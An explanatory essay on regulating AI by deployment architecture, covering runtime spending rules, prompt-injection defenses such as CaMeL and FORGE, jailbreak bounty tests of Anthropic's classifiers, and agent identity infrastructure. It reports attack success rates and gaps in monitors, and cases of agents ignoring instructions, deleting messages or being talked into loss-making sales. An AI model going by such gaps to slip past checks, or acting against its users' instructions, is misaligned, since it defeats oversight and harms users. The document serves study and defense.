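# Governing AI Behavior Through Deployment Architecture

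## What does it mean to regulate by architecture?

Regulation by architecture means steering people's behavior by changing their surroundings. A residential street may have both a speed limit and a speed bump. The limit is a command that drivers can break, and they are fined only if somebody notices. The bump slows every car that reaches it, at any hour, without a police officer or court. It is also cruder, because it slows ambulances too, whereas the law can exempt them from the limit.

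Legal scholars took up this contrast in the 1990s while asking how governments could regulate the internet, and it has come up again with artificial intelligence. A company that does not want its AI model to help with mass surveillance, for example, can train the model to refuse. It can also run software around the model that blocks such requests, write a ban into its contracts, or rely on its customers' sense of what is acceptable. In 2026, the choice among these methods became a dispute over how the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic could hold the US military to limits on the use of their models. Most of the vocabulary for discussing these choices comes from the earlier scholarship on the internet.

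### Four constraints on a person

In the 1990s the American judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference on internet law that the subject made no more sense than a "law of the horse", and that legal academics should leave it to judges, lawyers and technologists. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor in the audience, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that studying the internet could show something general about regulation, because a kind of constraint that lawyers usually overlook is easy to see there.

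Lessig describes four constraints on behavior. Law and social norms both work by threatening punishment, but a community enforces norms without a central authority. Markets constrain through price. Architecture is the physical world as people find it, including what other people built. For example, walls limit snooping, and a highway between two neighborhoods keeps their residents apart. Online, the counterpart of architecture is code, by which Lessig means the software and hardware that make up the network. Code determines whether a visitor needs a password, whether a purchase leaves a trace, and whether two people can exchange messages nobody else can read.

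*Code v2* (Lessig, 2006) applies the scheme to smoking, drawing the smoker as a "pathetic dot" surrounded by the four constraints. A statute bars sales to anyone under eighteen. Custom requires smokers to ask before lighting up in someone else's car. Cigarettes cost money. Their design also constrains the smoker, since added nicotine makes them harder to give up and a strong smell reduces the number of places where anyone can smoke them. The sum of these constraints regulates the smoker, so a change in one can strengthen or cancel another.

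The constraints differ in when they take effect, which matters a lot for AI. Law, in Lessig's narrow sense, punishes after the act (*ex post*). Norms do too, but people who have absorbed a norm also restrain themselves beforehand (*ex ante*). Price and architecture operate at the moment of the act, as when a brick wall blocks someone trying to pass.

Law and architecture also differ in what they leave a person to decide. Tien, in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, describes law as rules that people think about when choosing how to act and that other people must then decide to enforce, whereas architecture sets the conditions under which people choose. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, argue that a rule guides people only while they can realistically break it. Their example, taken from the legal theorist Roger Brownsword, is golf carts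 under satellite control that cannot leave the designated path. The driver of such a cart is not obeying a rule about staying on the path, because the driver has no way to disobey. By this test the speed bump is a mixed case, since a driver in a hurry can still take it at full speed and accept the damage to the suspension. Many limits on AI are mixed cases too.

Before Lessig, Reidenberg (1997) argued in *Lex Informatica* that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on everyone who uses a network, and that policymakers should understand these rules and deliberately encourage them. He counted network standards, system configurations and even users' own settings, which act as local defaults, among the sources of such rules. Katyal (2022) credits his theory with providing the backbone for Lessig's book. But Lessig feared that careless or government-ordered design would produce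 a culture of control, while Reidenberg hoped that good design would solve the problem of enforcing law on a network that crosses national borders.

Cohen (2023) prefers Reidenberg's account to Lessig's, and finds Lessig's four forces too simple and too flat. The criticism has some merit, because Lessig's scheme is better for listing the means of regulation than for explaining power. Lessig himself concedes that markets exist only because property and contract law support them, but a diagram of four equal ovals hides this. The diagram also doesn't show who exerts each force. One AI company may train a model, run the software around it and draft the contract for its use, yet the diagram would show three separate constraints.

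### Law acting through the other three

A legislature that wants to reduce smoking can regulate smokers directly by banning it. It can also tax cigarettes, pay for an advertising campaign, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine. Lessig calls these last three indirect regulation because the law changes the price, the norm or the design, which then constrains the smoker. Every regulator uses some mix of direct and indirect means, and the right mix depends on how easily each constraint can change. For example, medieval rulers could do little to regulate behavior through buildings, while a modern office manager can put staff in transparent cubicles.

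Car radio theft shows why a regulator might choose to regulate indirectly. Lessig compares life in prison for radio thieves with an electronic lock that ties each radio to one car, so that a stolen radio is useless. Both might stop the thefts, but the lock is probably cheaper and avoids a barbaric punishment for a minor crime. He does not conclude that the efficient means is always the just one, since life in prison for illegal parking would also stop the offense after very few convictions.

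Lessig's proposal for protecting children online uses the mechanism that matters most for AI. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, but a website in the 1990s could not, so laws against selling pornography to minors had little effect online. Lessig proposed a statute requiring browser makers to offer a "kids-mode" that tells websites the user is a minor, and requiring websites that receive the signal to block the material. Two companies then made about 90 percent of browsers, and neither could hide from regulators. A law that applied to them would change what millions of people encountered online without directly regulating them. The ease of this approach also troubled Lessig, because people who never hear of a rule have little chance to object to it.

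Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, brought the argument from the internet back to ordinary lawmaking. He distinguished "fiat", a law that forbids an act and punishes offenders, from "structure", a law that changes the arrangements that make the act easy. Suppose the post office collected mail in open wicker baskets and nosy neighbors kept reading it. Regulating by fiat would mean heavier sentences and an occasional policeman watching a basket, while regulating by structure would mean replacing the baskets with steel mailboxes with hinged slots. The post office in fact uses these mailboxes, and most people never think of breaking into them.

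Cheng's proposals for speeding show two ways that structure can regulate behavior. A speed camera leaves drivers free to speed but makes it likely that they will be caught, so it depends on a working system of fines. There is some evidence that cameras work. In British Columbia, the share of drivers speeding near camera sites fell from 66 to 40 percent. A governor, a device that caps the speed of the engine, prevents speeding and needs no fines. Cheng also suggests an alarm that sounds until the driver slows down, which still allows speeding in an emergency. AI companies face the same choice between detection and prevention. Recording what customers ask and suspending offenders works like a camera, while giving the model no connection to the payment system works like a governor.

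Cheng acknowledges the limits of this approach. Someone with an acetylene torch can still open a steel mailbox. Some behavior has no central institution through which a law could reach it, so a city that wants homeowners to shovel their sidewalks has to address the homeowners. People who rely on built-in limits may also stop policing themselves, though Cheng found little research on this. He responds to the first problem by arguing that structure reduces offenders to a determined few, whom the police can then handle. That argument is strong for mail theft and speeding, where society can tolerate a few violations, but weaker for any use of AI in which a single violation would be a disaster.

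### How software differs from concrete

Lessig treated code as simply the architecture of the internet. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, thought this half right and argued that software is a separate kind of regulator with three defining properties. It is automated, so once written it decides each case without further human involvement, much as a locked door stops a thief when no guard is there. It is immediate, meaning it prevents an act instead of punishing it. Software shares these two properties with a wall, but it is also plastic, meaning that programmers can build almost any rule they can state exactly. His example is a virtual soda machine that serves only customers who have never hit or shaken another vending machine. A wall could not enforce such an intricate rule, which is more typical of law.

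Grimmelmann derives four consequences from these properties:

- Software applies rules and not standards. A rule, such as a limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes the result in advance; a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves it to somebody's judgment. A fact that the programmer did not provide for cannot count, and there is nobody to whom a user could plead an emergency.
- It can regulate people who have no way to find out where the line runs.
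- It applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Neighbors can let a legal right lapse by not going to court, but parties to a decision made by software can at best try to undo it afterwards.
- It is fragile. A hacker can turn a program against its owner, and one wrong bit can break it completely, which does not happen to highways.

From this list he predicts that software will regulate online auctions well, because their rules are simple and everyone understands them. He expects it to work poorly for copy protection of music and films, partly because one failure can undo the whole scheme.

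How much of this applies to AI depends on the part of the system. A spending cap in the program around a model is exactly the kind of software Grimmelmann describes, but the model itself does not quite fit. He assumes a programmer who settles the response to every input beforehand, whereas nobody writes out a language model's answers, which come from training on enormous amounts of text. He partly anticipated this with Deep Blue, the chess computer, whose program fixed every move even though its programmers could not have stated the rule it followed. A language model departs further from his assumption because it can respond to facts that no programmer listed, including a plea of special circumstances. That makes it closer to a judge applying a standard than to a soda machine, but it also means that a false plea may work as well as a true one.

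### Two subjects of regulation

Lessig's dot represents a person being regulated. With AI there are two dots, one for the model and one for the people who direct it. These people may work for the developer, which trains the model, or for the deployer, which puts it to use, or they may be ordinary users. *Normative active inference* (2025) similarly distinguishes between governing AI agents as software and governing the "actors" in the industry, such as providers and deployers.

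A fine cannot deter a program that owns no money. For this reason, Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against managing AI through incentives and penalties, as the law manages human agents. They would use the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, as a list of harms to avoid, and let engineers decide how to prevent them. Penalties do reach the companies that deploy AI. When Air Canada's customer service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a fare, the airline was held responsible.

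Researchers disagree about whether norms can govern a model. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) holds that they cannot, because systems that work by optimization, including language models, lack the internal machinery for being bound by a norm. It argues that people who assume otherwise get hurt, and one of its cases concerns lawyers who relied on such a system as if it checked the evidence before making a claim. It concludes that deployers should manage such a system as a sophisticated but unreliable instrument. *Normative active inference* disagrees and proposes agents that weigh legal norms as they act. Its support is a simulation, which shows that such agents could be built in principle but leaves open whether commercial language models work this way. This dispute matters less than it may seem for comparing ways to regulate a model, because training changes how a model responds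 whether or not the result counts as being governed by norms. The skeptical argument is still a reason not to rely on training alone.

The model is also architecture for its users. When it declines a request, it stops the user much like a locked door would, and the developer decided in training which requests it would decline. This adds a link to Lessig's chain of indirect regulation, since a statute can act on the developer, the developer on the model, and the model on the user. But users can argue with the model, unlike a door, and sometimes persuade it to comply.

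### Weights, system prompts, APIs and agents

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it responds. Training adjusts them in small steps until the responses come closer to what the developer wants. The tendency to refuse a dangerous request is spread across a great many of these numbers rather than stored in one. The weights are kept as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines or train it further, for instance to make it stop refusing. Many developers therefore keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send in requests. Others publish them as "open weights" for anyone to download, and cannot take them back afterward.

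A *system prompt* is a set of ordinary-language instructions that the company running a product gives the model before the user's text. An airline might write that the assistant should discuss only bookings and must never promise a refund. The company can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model. But the model receives the prompt as text, just as it receives the user's words, and the prompt makes some responses more likely without making others impossible. In this respect it is more like an instruction to a new employee than a wall. Users ordinarily can't see or edit the prompt, however, so for them it is still part of the product's architecture.

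An *API*, or application programming interface, is a fixed interface through which one program can request actions from another. A hotel's API might accept a date, a room type and a card number but offer no operation for reading other guests' records. A program that connects to it can then book a room but cannot browse the guest list, whatever request it sends. Customers usually reach an AI model through its developer's API, where the developer can inspect requests or cut a customer off. The model, in turn, reaches the outside world largely through other companies' APIs. Desai and Riedl put much of their confidence in this second arrangement, in which the receiving program can refuse a request. They consider it arguably stronger than the discipline that law imposes on a human agent. That seems right, but only where the interface's owner has thought about what to leave out.

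An *agent* is an AI system that acts on other systems with limited human supervision. It does this through a program around the model. The model outputs a request for an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. Desai and Riedl imagine telling an agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora and finding the trip arranged and paid for within the hour. According to *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), the technology became capable of this kind of delegation in late 2025, and the obstacle now is often a lack of permission, because existing law and terms of service let online platforms block agents with almost no restriction. Agents also need common ways to connect. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol,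 which lets them communicate with one another.

In a small experiment, Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in the company's office, and Desai and Riedl recount that people talked it into selling goods at a loss. Better training or a stricter system prompt might have made Claude more likely to refuse. A checkout program that rejected any price below cost would have stopped those sales no matter what anybody said to the model, but it would also have blocked a sensible clearance sale.

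### The four levers

Lessig's list needs to change for AI. Law and norms still apply, but architecture splits in two, because limits inside a model and limits around it work differently and different parties may control them. The limits inside are in the model's weights, while those around it operate at *runtime*, the period when the model is in use, through the software that runs, feeds and checks it. A model's *deployment architecture* consists of where it runs, what it connects to and which checks surround it. Markets still matter, since a price per request limits how much anyone uses a model, and competition affects how strict a company can be. But a price seldom distinguishes a harmful use from a harmless one, which leaves four levers for limiting what an AI system does: law, norms, the model's weights and its deployment architecture.

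| Lever | When it acts | On whom | What a breach looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer sets the limit in training; it operates each time the model responds | The model, and through it every user | The model does what its training was meant to prevent, because a user talked it round, the training did not cover the case, or somebody with a copy retrained it |
| Runtime | At the moment of each request, response or action | The model's inputs, outputs and connections, and the people using it | A request or action slips past a check or takes a route that has none, or the operator switches the check off |
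| Law | Mostly after the act, through penalties or compensation; beforehand through deterrence, licenses and court orders | Developers, deployers and users; never the model directly | A person or company does the forbidden thing, and a court or agency may or may not respond |
| Norms | Beforehand, where people have absorbed them; afterwards, through criticism and lost reputation | People and companies; the model only so far as training or instructions pass the norm on | A company departs from common practice or from its own pledge, and others may or may not object |

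## How can the software around a model limit what it does?

An agent's model only writes text, and each of the programs that turn this text into searches, orders and payments can include a limit on what the agent does. Desai and Riedl illustrate this with a shopper named Marla, who asks an AI agent called Orion to buy the best phonograph it can find for under $500. They invented Orion and the online shop, Yangtze, but every part of the transaction already exists.

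### One purchase, step by step

Before Marla's request reaches the model, Orion's software adds a system prompt to it. The prompt contains general instructions and a *tool specification*, a structured description of each outside program the model may call on. Desai and Riedl's example, for a weather service, gives the tool's name and purpose and lists two required inputs, a place and a temperature unit (Celsius or Fahrenheit). A purchasing tool might require a product number, a seller and a price. The operator can limit the agent at this stage by leaving a tool out. If Orion has no tool for bank transfers, a request for one ends in an apology or an error message. But a single broad tool can remove this limit. OpenClaw, a popular agent program that runs on the user's own computer, can execute any command the user could type, so it has no short list of possible actions.

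The model then writes a request to search for phonographs, and Orion's software passes it to the search company's API. The software can reject a request that lacks a required input, in which case the model will get an error and probably try again. This check doesn't catch a well-formed request for the wrong thing. Orion next queries the APIs of several shops, which return products, sellers, ratings and prices. Nothing in this step filters out false ratings.

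Orion shows Marla a few options and recommends a phonograph from Yangtze at $399 plus tax, and she agrees. Her answer is the only check in the sequence based directly on what she wants. It is reliable only if the software locks the purchasing tool until she replies. If the system prompt only tells the model to ask first, the model may skip the question.

Orion now calls Yangtze's purchase API and sends Marla's address, card details and *credentials*, meaning data such as a password or digital key that ties the request to her account. Yangtze's software can refuse the request if the credentials are wrong or the phonograph is out of stock. Valid credentials show that the caller holds Marla's key, but not that Marla wanted this purchase or even that the caller is an agent, which is a problem for shared identity systems.

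Yangtze's software in turn calls the API of Marla's bank, which returns either a success signal or a decline. If the payment succeeds, Yangtze ships the phonograph and Orion passes on a confirmation number. If Marla has asked her bank to alert her to any transaction above $250, she gets an email and can ask the card company to stop the payment. She can also contest it later through a *chargeback*, which reverses the transaction. Both remedies depend on Marla noticing that something is wrong.

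In a second example from Desai and Riedl, Marla, now a historian, asks a different agent for any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The cheapest copy costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. The agent orders it, but the card company declines the charge because it exceeds her credit limit. Desai and Riedl conclude that existing commerce copes well with agents that exceed their authority. That holds in this case, but a credit limit mainly protects the lender. With a $5,000 limit, a $4,000 book would have gone through. To hold the agent to Marla's own budget, someone has to write that budget down as a rule.

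### A spending rule and three purchases

Suppose Orion's operator adds this condition to the purchasing tool:

> Allow the purchase if (amount + total already spent ≤ $500) and (seller is on the approved list). Otherwise refuse it.

Yangtze is on the list, and Marla has spent nothing so far. Orion then attempts three purchases in a row:

| Purchase | Amount | Already spent | New total would be | Seller on list? | Result |
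|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonograph from Yangtze | $431 with tax | $0 | $431 | Yes | Allowed |
| Speakers from Yangtze | $95 | $431 | $526 | Yes | Refused, over the total |
| Records from a small shop | $40 | $431 | $471 | No | Refused, seller not on the list |

The rule needs a running total because a $500 cap on each purchase would have allowed the speakers and any number of further orders. The drawback is that the rule can also block honest sellers, possibly including the small shop selling the records. In all three cases the program only compares numbers and names, without consulting the model.

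Even a rule this short is easy to get wrong. The program has to take the amount from the shop's final bill, because the model might forget the tax and exceed the cap. It also has to keep the total somewhere the model cannot edit. If Orion sends two orders at once and the program checks both before recording either, both may pass even if together they exceed the cap, so the program should set the money aside when it approves an order. Orion must also have no other way to pay, because a model that can type Marla's card number into any web page can get around the rule in the purchasing tool.

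*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) ranks the places where a rule like this could be enforced. An instruction in the prompt is the weakest. Code in the program that runs the agent is stronger, although the agent may find a route the code does not cover. A check inside the tool is stronger still, and a check outside the agent's software, such as at a company's network gateway, is the strongest. By this reasoning, a prepaid card with $500 on it would enforce Marla's budget better than anything Orion's operator could write, but it would not enforce the list of sellers.

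### Instructions, second models and fixed rules

Marla's limit could also be an *instruction*, a sentence in the prompt telling the model never to spend more than $500 in total. Instructions are flexible and easy to write, but nothing in a system prompt is binding on the model. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) calls them a best-effort measure that gives no formal guarantee. Desai and Riedl mention a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent deleted messages instead of following her instructions about archiving email.

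In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue for instructing the model to consult a set of written rules before every consequential action, and then to proceed, correct itself or ask a person. They draw on research on organizations, where employees who have absorbed a rule apply it to new situations and follow it when nobody is watching, while compliance that depends on surveillance breaks down without it. The comparison with employees is weak, because Bandara and colleagues concede that a model does not absorb rules in this way but reasons about them afresh each time, and may rule differently on the same question in different runs. Such variation is tolerable in matters of judgment, but not for a limit that has to hold every time.

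Instructions are least reliable when an agent reads material written by strangers, because the model may mistake text on a web page for a command, a problem called *prompt injection*. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested two defenses that change only the prompt. One repeats the user's request after each tool result, and the other marks outside text as untrusted. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, planted commands took effect in 38 percent of test cases without a defense, 31 percent with the repeated request and 28 percent with the marking. The marking worked better with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, where the rate fell from 12 to 4 percent. Neither defense interfered much with the agents' ordinary work, so both are worth using, but they still let many planted commands through.

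A *probabilistic check* uses a second model, usually a classifier, to score a request or response and block it if the score is above some threshold. Banks' fraud detectors work like this. The check doesn't depend on the first model following instructions, but it misses some violations and blocks some harmless requests. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. The check's advantage over an instruction is that engineers can test it separately, estimate both error rates and choose a balance.

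A *fixed rule*, like the condition on Marla's purchases, gives the same result whenever the facts are the same. Such rules can be more subtle than a spending cap. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a system in which a monitor outside the model checks each action against written conditions before it happens. In their main example, the monitor blocks an email if it goes to an outside recipient, carries sensitive information and depends on untrusted input. To test the last two conditions, the monitor records which documents and messages fed into each step and traces the email back to them. The agent can therefore email an outsider a summary of a public report, but not one that draws on both a stranger's document and a confidential file.

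The guarantee depends on Palumbo and colleagues' assumptions that the policy expresses what the user intended and that the monitor's records are accurate. If nobody has labeled a file as sensitive, the email goes out. FORGE also lets a rule treat a classifier's output as a fact, and such a rule is only as reliable as the classifier.

### What a classifier blocks, and what it costs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers started with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate examples of both kinds, then trained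 two classifiers on them. One screens the user's input. The other scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway. If the policy changes, the developers can edit the list and generate new training examples.

Anthropic first tested a prototype, inviting 405 people to get past it and offering rewards of up to $15,000. Each was given the same ten forbidden questions and asked to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single way of prompting that defeats the safeguards on nearly all of them. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, although participants did extract some harmful information. One report looked like a complete success at first, but the classifier had flagged the answers correctly, and a bug in the surrounding software had let up to 128 further tokens (words or pieces of words) through.

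The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far more than a commercial product could. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more practical version and ran an automated test. With the new classifiers, the system refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without them. Refusals of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computation. The two results should not be combined, because the low refusal rate comes from this later version and only the prototype withstood thousands of hours of human effort.

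*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs 3.5 percent of the computing that the previous generation needed. It judges each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. A *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while writing, monitors all traffic with almost no extra computing. When the probe's score is high, which happened for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a separate classifier examines the exchange and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic, where it flagged one in 2,000 requests for refusal.

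The refusal rates of 0.38 and 0.05 percent aren't comparable, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073 percent for their own version of the previous system. The reduction in computation is much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

The evidence that the new system is robust is good but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious weakness, but no universal jailbreak that covered all eight target questions. In the previous system, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about four in the new system, so finding only one is encouraging but not conclusive. No one found a universal jailbreak of this kind in an intermediate version during its reward program either, but experts working outside the program found some. All of these figures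 come from the company that sells the model.

Weapons chemistry suits a classifier fairly well because specialists can describe what is forbidden and generate many examples of it. A classifier for purchases Marla would regret would have a much less precise description and far fewer examples to learn from.

### CaMeL and the tasks it gives up

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a defense against prompt injection that does not try to recognize harmful text. It limits what outside text can affect. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design, which is easiest to follow with Marla's phonograph:

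1. A planning model reads only Marla's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short computer program: search the shops, choose the best-rated phonograph under $500, ask Marla, and buy it if she agrees.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps the shops' pages away from the planning model.
3. Where the program needs something from a page, such as a rating, a second model reads the page and returns the answer. This "quarantined" model has no access to tools.
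4. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and can apply fixed rules before each tool call, for example that card details may go only to the chosen shop.

A misleading product page can still affect which phonograph is chosen, because the choice depends on what the pages contain. But the page cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing it before any page was loaded.

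The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying a bill or booking a hotel. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives CaMeL's main result as 77 percent of tasks solved, against 84 percent for an undefended agent. That is a small loss for a guarantee, but its size depends heavily on the model. *AgentSys* (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and found that CaMeL cut the success rate of planted commands from 31 percent to zero but also cut the share of tasks completed from 64 to 30 percent.

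How much CaMeL limits an agent's usefulness depends even more on the tasks. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 new tasks, including shopping tasks, that all require such changes. An undefended agent running on GPT-4o completed 53 percent of them. With CaMeL, agents running on GPT-4o and three other models completed none. For instance, a checkout page may require the customer to log in first, or a shop may send a code by email. An ordinary agent can handle the extra step and continue, but CaMeL cannot add a step that is missing from its program.

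Planted commands never succeeded against CaMeL in this test either, but that means little because the agent completed none of the tasks. That failure partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the tasks, all of which needed flexibility that CaMeL deliberately gives up. Real work presumably falls somewhere between their benchmark and AgentDojo. One compromise is a system called DRIFT, which starts from a plan but lets a separate checker approve departures from it. With GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30 percent of the new tasks, and planted commands succeeded in less than 1 percent of cases.

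Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with newer models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models seem to write better plans, so this drop may keep shrinking. Most failures still came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a helper agent could not find figures for the requested dates and returned figures for other dates, and the program continued as usual.

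They also found that protecting each agent separately does not fully protect a group, because one agent's data can become part of the next agent's instructions. In a separate test, planted commands succeeded on average 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time with each agent protected separately. The rate fell to zero once they also kept data and instructions apart between agents.

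FORGE judges each action as it comes up instead of relying on a fixed plan, so it would allow a login step unless a rule forbade it. Palumbo and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as defenses that track information flow and completed substantially more tasks. But FORGE stops only what a rule describes, so more of the burden falls on the operator.

### Turning a legal duty into a runtime check

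The rules described so far are based on what a user or company wants. Besanson's SARC is a method for deriving rules from legal duties. Its worked example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use, and to override or reverse its output.

No program can test whether oversight is "effective", so a company first has to decide what the word means for its own business. In one example, a company uses an agent to order supplies and decides with its lawyers that a person must review every large order. A programmer turns this into a condition that is met when the agent is about to create a purchase order for €50,000 or more. The specification records the condition, where the duty comes from, what type of constraint it is, when the software tests the condition, and what happens if it is met. The software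 tests each order before it goes out and holds any that meets the condition for up to 600 seconds while a purchasing manager approves, changes or rejects it. If nobody responds in time, the software refuses the order. If the manager changes the order, the software checks the new version too. It also logs every step, so an auditor can compare the log with the specification without access to the model.

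The rule is easy to program, but most of its legal content is in the choice of €50,000 and 600 seconds, and neither number appears in Article 14. Besanson accepts that a system can produce spotless logs while enforcing a mistaken reading of the law. Office purchasing also isn't among the high-risk categories that Besanson lists from the Act, so the example illustrates the method rather than a duty that purchasing departments have. And an agent could place two orders of €49,000 without anyone reviewing them, because the condition, unlike Marla's, has no running total.

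Besanson also explains why software should block a forbidden action instead of just penalizing it. Suppose a shortcut breaks the rule with probability *ε*, bringing a penalty *M*, and otherwise earns the agent a reward *G*. The expected gain is (1 − *ε*)*G* − *εM*, which is positive whenever *ε* is less than *G*/(*G* + *M*). With a reward of 100 and a penalty of 10,000, the agent expects to gain from the shortcut as long as the chance of a violation is below about 1 percent. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero. The argument applies to agents that maximize a score, which only loosely describes a language model in use.

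Besanson tested SARC on 50 simulated batches of 1,000 purchase orders. When the company checked orders only afterwards, about 27 per batch broke the €50,000 rule. SARC reduced that number to zero, but so did simple if-then rules in the ordering software. SARC did better on the simulation's other rules, such as reviewing first-time suppliers, because it had a response for each of them. In a further run, where the check missed 10 percent of violations and the enforcement software failed 5 percent of the time, between three and four forbidden orders per batch got through. These results follow quite directly from the simulation's assumptions. Besanson also assumed, rather than measured, the 21 milliseconds that SARC adds to each step.

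The simulation is more useful for estimating how much human attention such a check requires. SARC sent about 160 of every 1,000 orders to a person. If reviewers cannot keep up, the software starts refusing sound orders that have waited 600 seconds. If reviewers hurry to avoid this, their approval becomes a formality. A company that installs such a check therefore has to decide how many reviewers to employ as well as where to set the threshold.

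### What a fixed rule cannot express

After the phonograph purchase, Marla has $69 left under her rule, which would let Orion spend it on an extended warranty from Yangtze that she will never use. Desai and Riedl cite a *Washington Post* columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Marla's rule would have allowed that too if the shop was approved.

A programmer could cap egg purchases at $10. That would stop the $31 purchase, but it would also block a $12 dozen during a shortage, when that might be a fair price and the customer might need eggs. Desai and Riedl note that an agent may struggle to judge what "over-spend" means when a product is truly scarce. More conditions, such as a comparison with last week's prices, would help only in situations the programmer foresaw. Whether a purchase is wise depends on what Marla wants and what else she could do with the money, and she may not know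 these things until she sees the options.

A sensible design therefore leaves this judgment to the model or to Marla and uses the fixed rule to limit the damage from a bad judgment. Orion may choose a poor phonograph, but it cannot lose her more than $500. This works well when the harm is a sum of money, but less well when the harm lies in the content or purpose of an action that the rules permit. A rule that restricts an agent to emailing existing customers does not stop it from sending them misleading emails. A rule can also limit which databases an agent may search, but the same search of phone records could help find a missing child or track a journalist, and the request may not show which.

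## What can shared infrastructure outside the AI system do?

Marla's $500 limit binds only Orion, because Orion's operator wrote it into Orion's software. Yangtze receives orders from many other agents and can't tell which of them have a spending rule, an approval step or any other safeguard. Some of their operators may be fraudsters who would never install safeguards.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organization loses control as its agents deal with outsiders. A company that runs every agent in a system can set rules for all of them. Companies that share a marketplace depend on rules they have agreed on. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and protection depends largely on public infrastructure and collective action.

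### Driver training and traffic lights

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training or prompting an agent to a driver training program. Roads also have traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras, which affect all drivers regardless of their training. The AI counterpart is *agent infrastructure*: technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how they interact with the world. By this definition, Marla's bank alert is infrastructure, but an instruction in Orion's system prompt is not.

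Chan and colleagues give several reasons why changing each agent is not enough. Malicious operators don't want to make their agents safer. Well-intentioned developers still struggle to make agents resist manipulation, so the people and services an agent deals with, its *counterparties*, may want assurance from somewhere else. Other problems come from how agents interact rather than from a fault in any one of them. Even well-behaved agents need a common way to communicate and make agreements, just as careful drivers who meet at a crossing need a rule about who goes first.

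Infrastructure can also put pressure on developers to add safeguards. Browsers warn users about websites that don't encrypt traffic with HTTPS, and a certification system could similarly warn agents against dealing with agents that lack certain safeguards. Those agents could then do less harm because few others would deal with them.

The traffic analogy is too optimistic in one respect. A public authority can put a light at a junction and require every car to carry a license plate, but nobody has that power over all AI agents, so someone has to choose to adopt each mechanism. Chan and colleagues point out that human review and ways of undoing mistakes help even a company that adopts them alone, whereas agent IDs are useless until other parties recognize them.

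### Tying an agent to a person

*Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. First, someone verifies a legal identity, as when a bank checks Marla's passport. Then a technical system links that identity to her agent or to particular actions. The link must be to an *agent instance*, one running copy with its own user, history and tools, because thousands of other customers may be using Orion at the same time.

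The result works like a license plate, which lets the authorities find a driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. A trusted intermediary could hold Marla's identity and release it only for a legal claim, much as internet providers share customer records in criminal investigations. The intermediary could also confirm that a real person is behind the agent without revealing who.

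Large platforms would have to adopt identity binding for it to spread, and they have reasons to, such as preventing fraud. Chan and colleagues mention a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. But many services know their users only by a pseudonym, and agents that deal directly with each other have no comparable way to check identities. Someone can also remove identity data attached to a message.

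Yangtze may know who is responsible for an agent without knowing whether the agent works properly. *Certification* is meant to help with this. It starts from a claim about, for example, which tools the agent can use or whether it deletes confidential information, and produces a certificate that a counterparty can check. For certification to work, developers must submit to checks, auditors must carry them out, and counterparties must care about the result.

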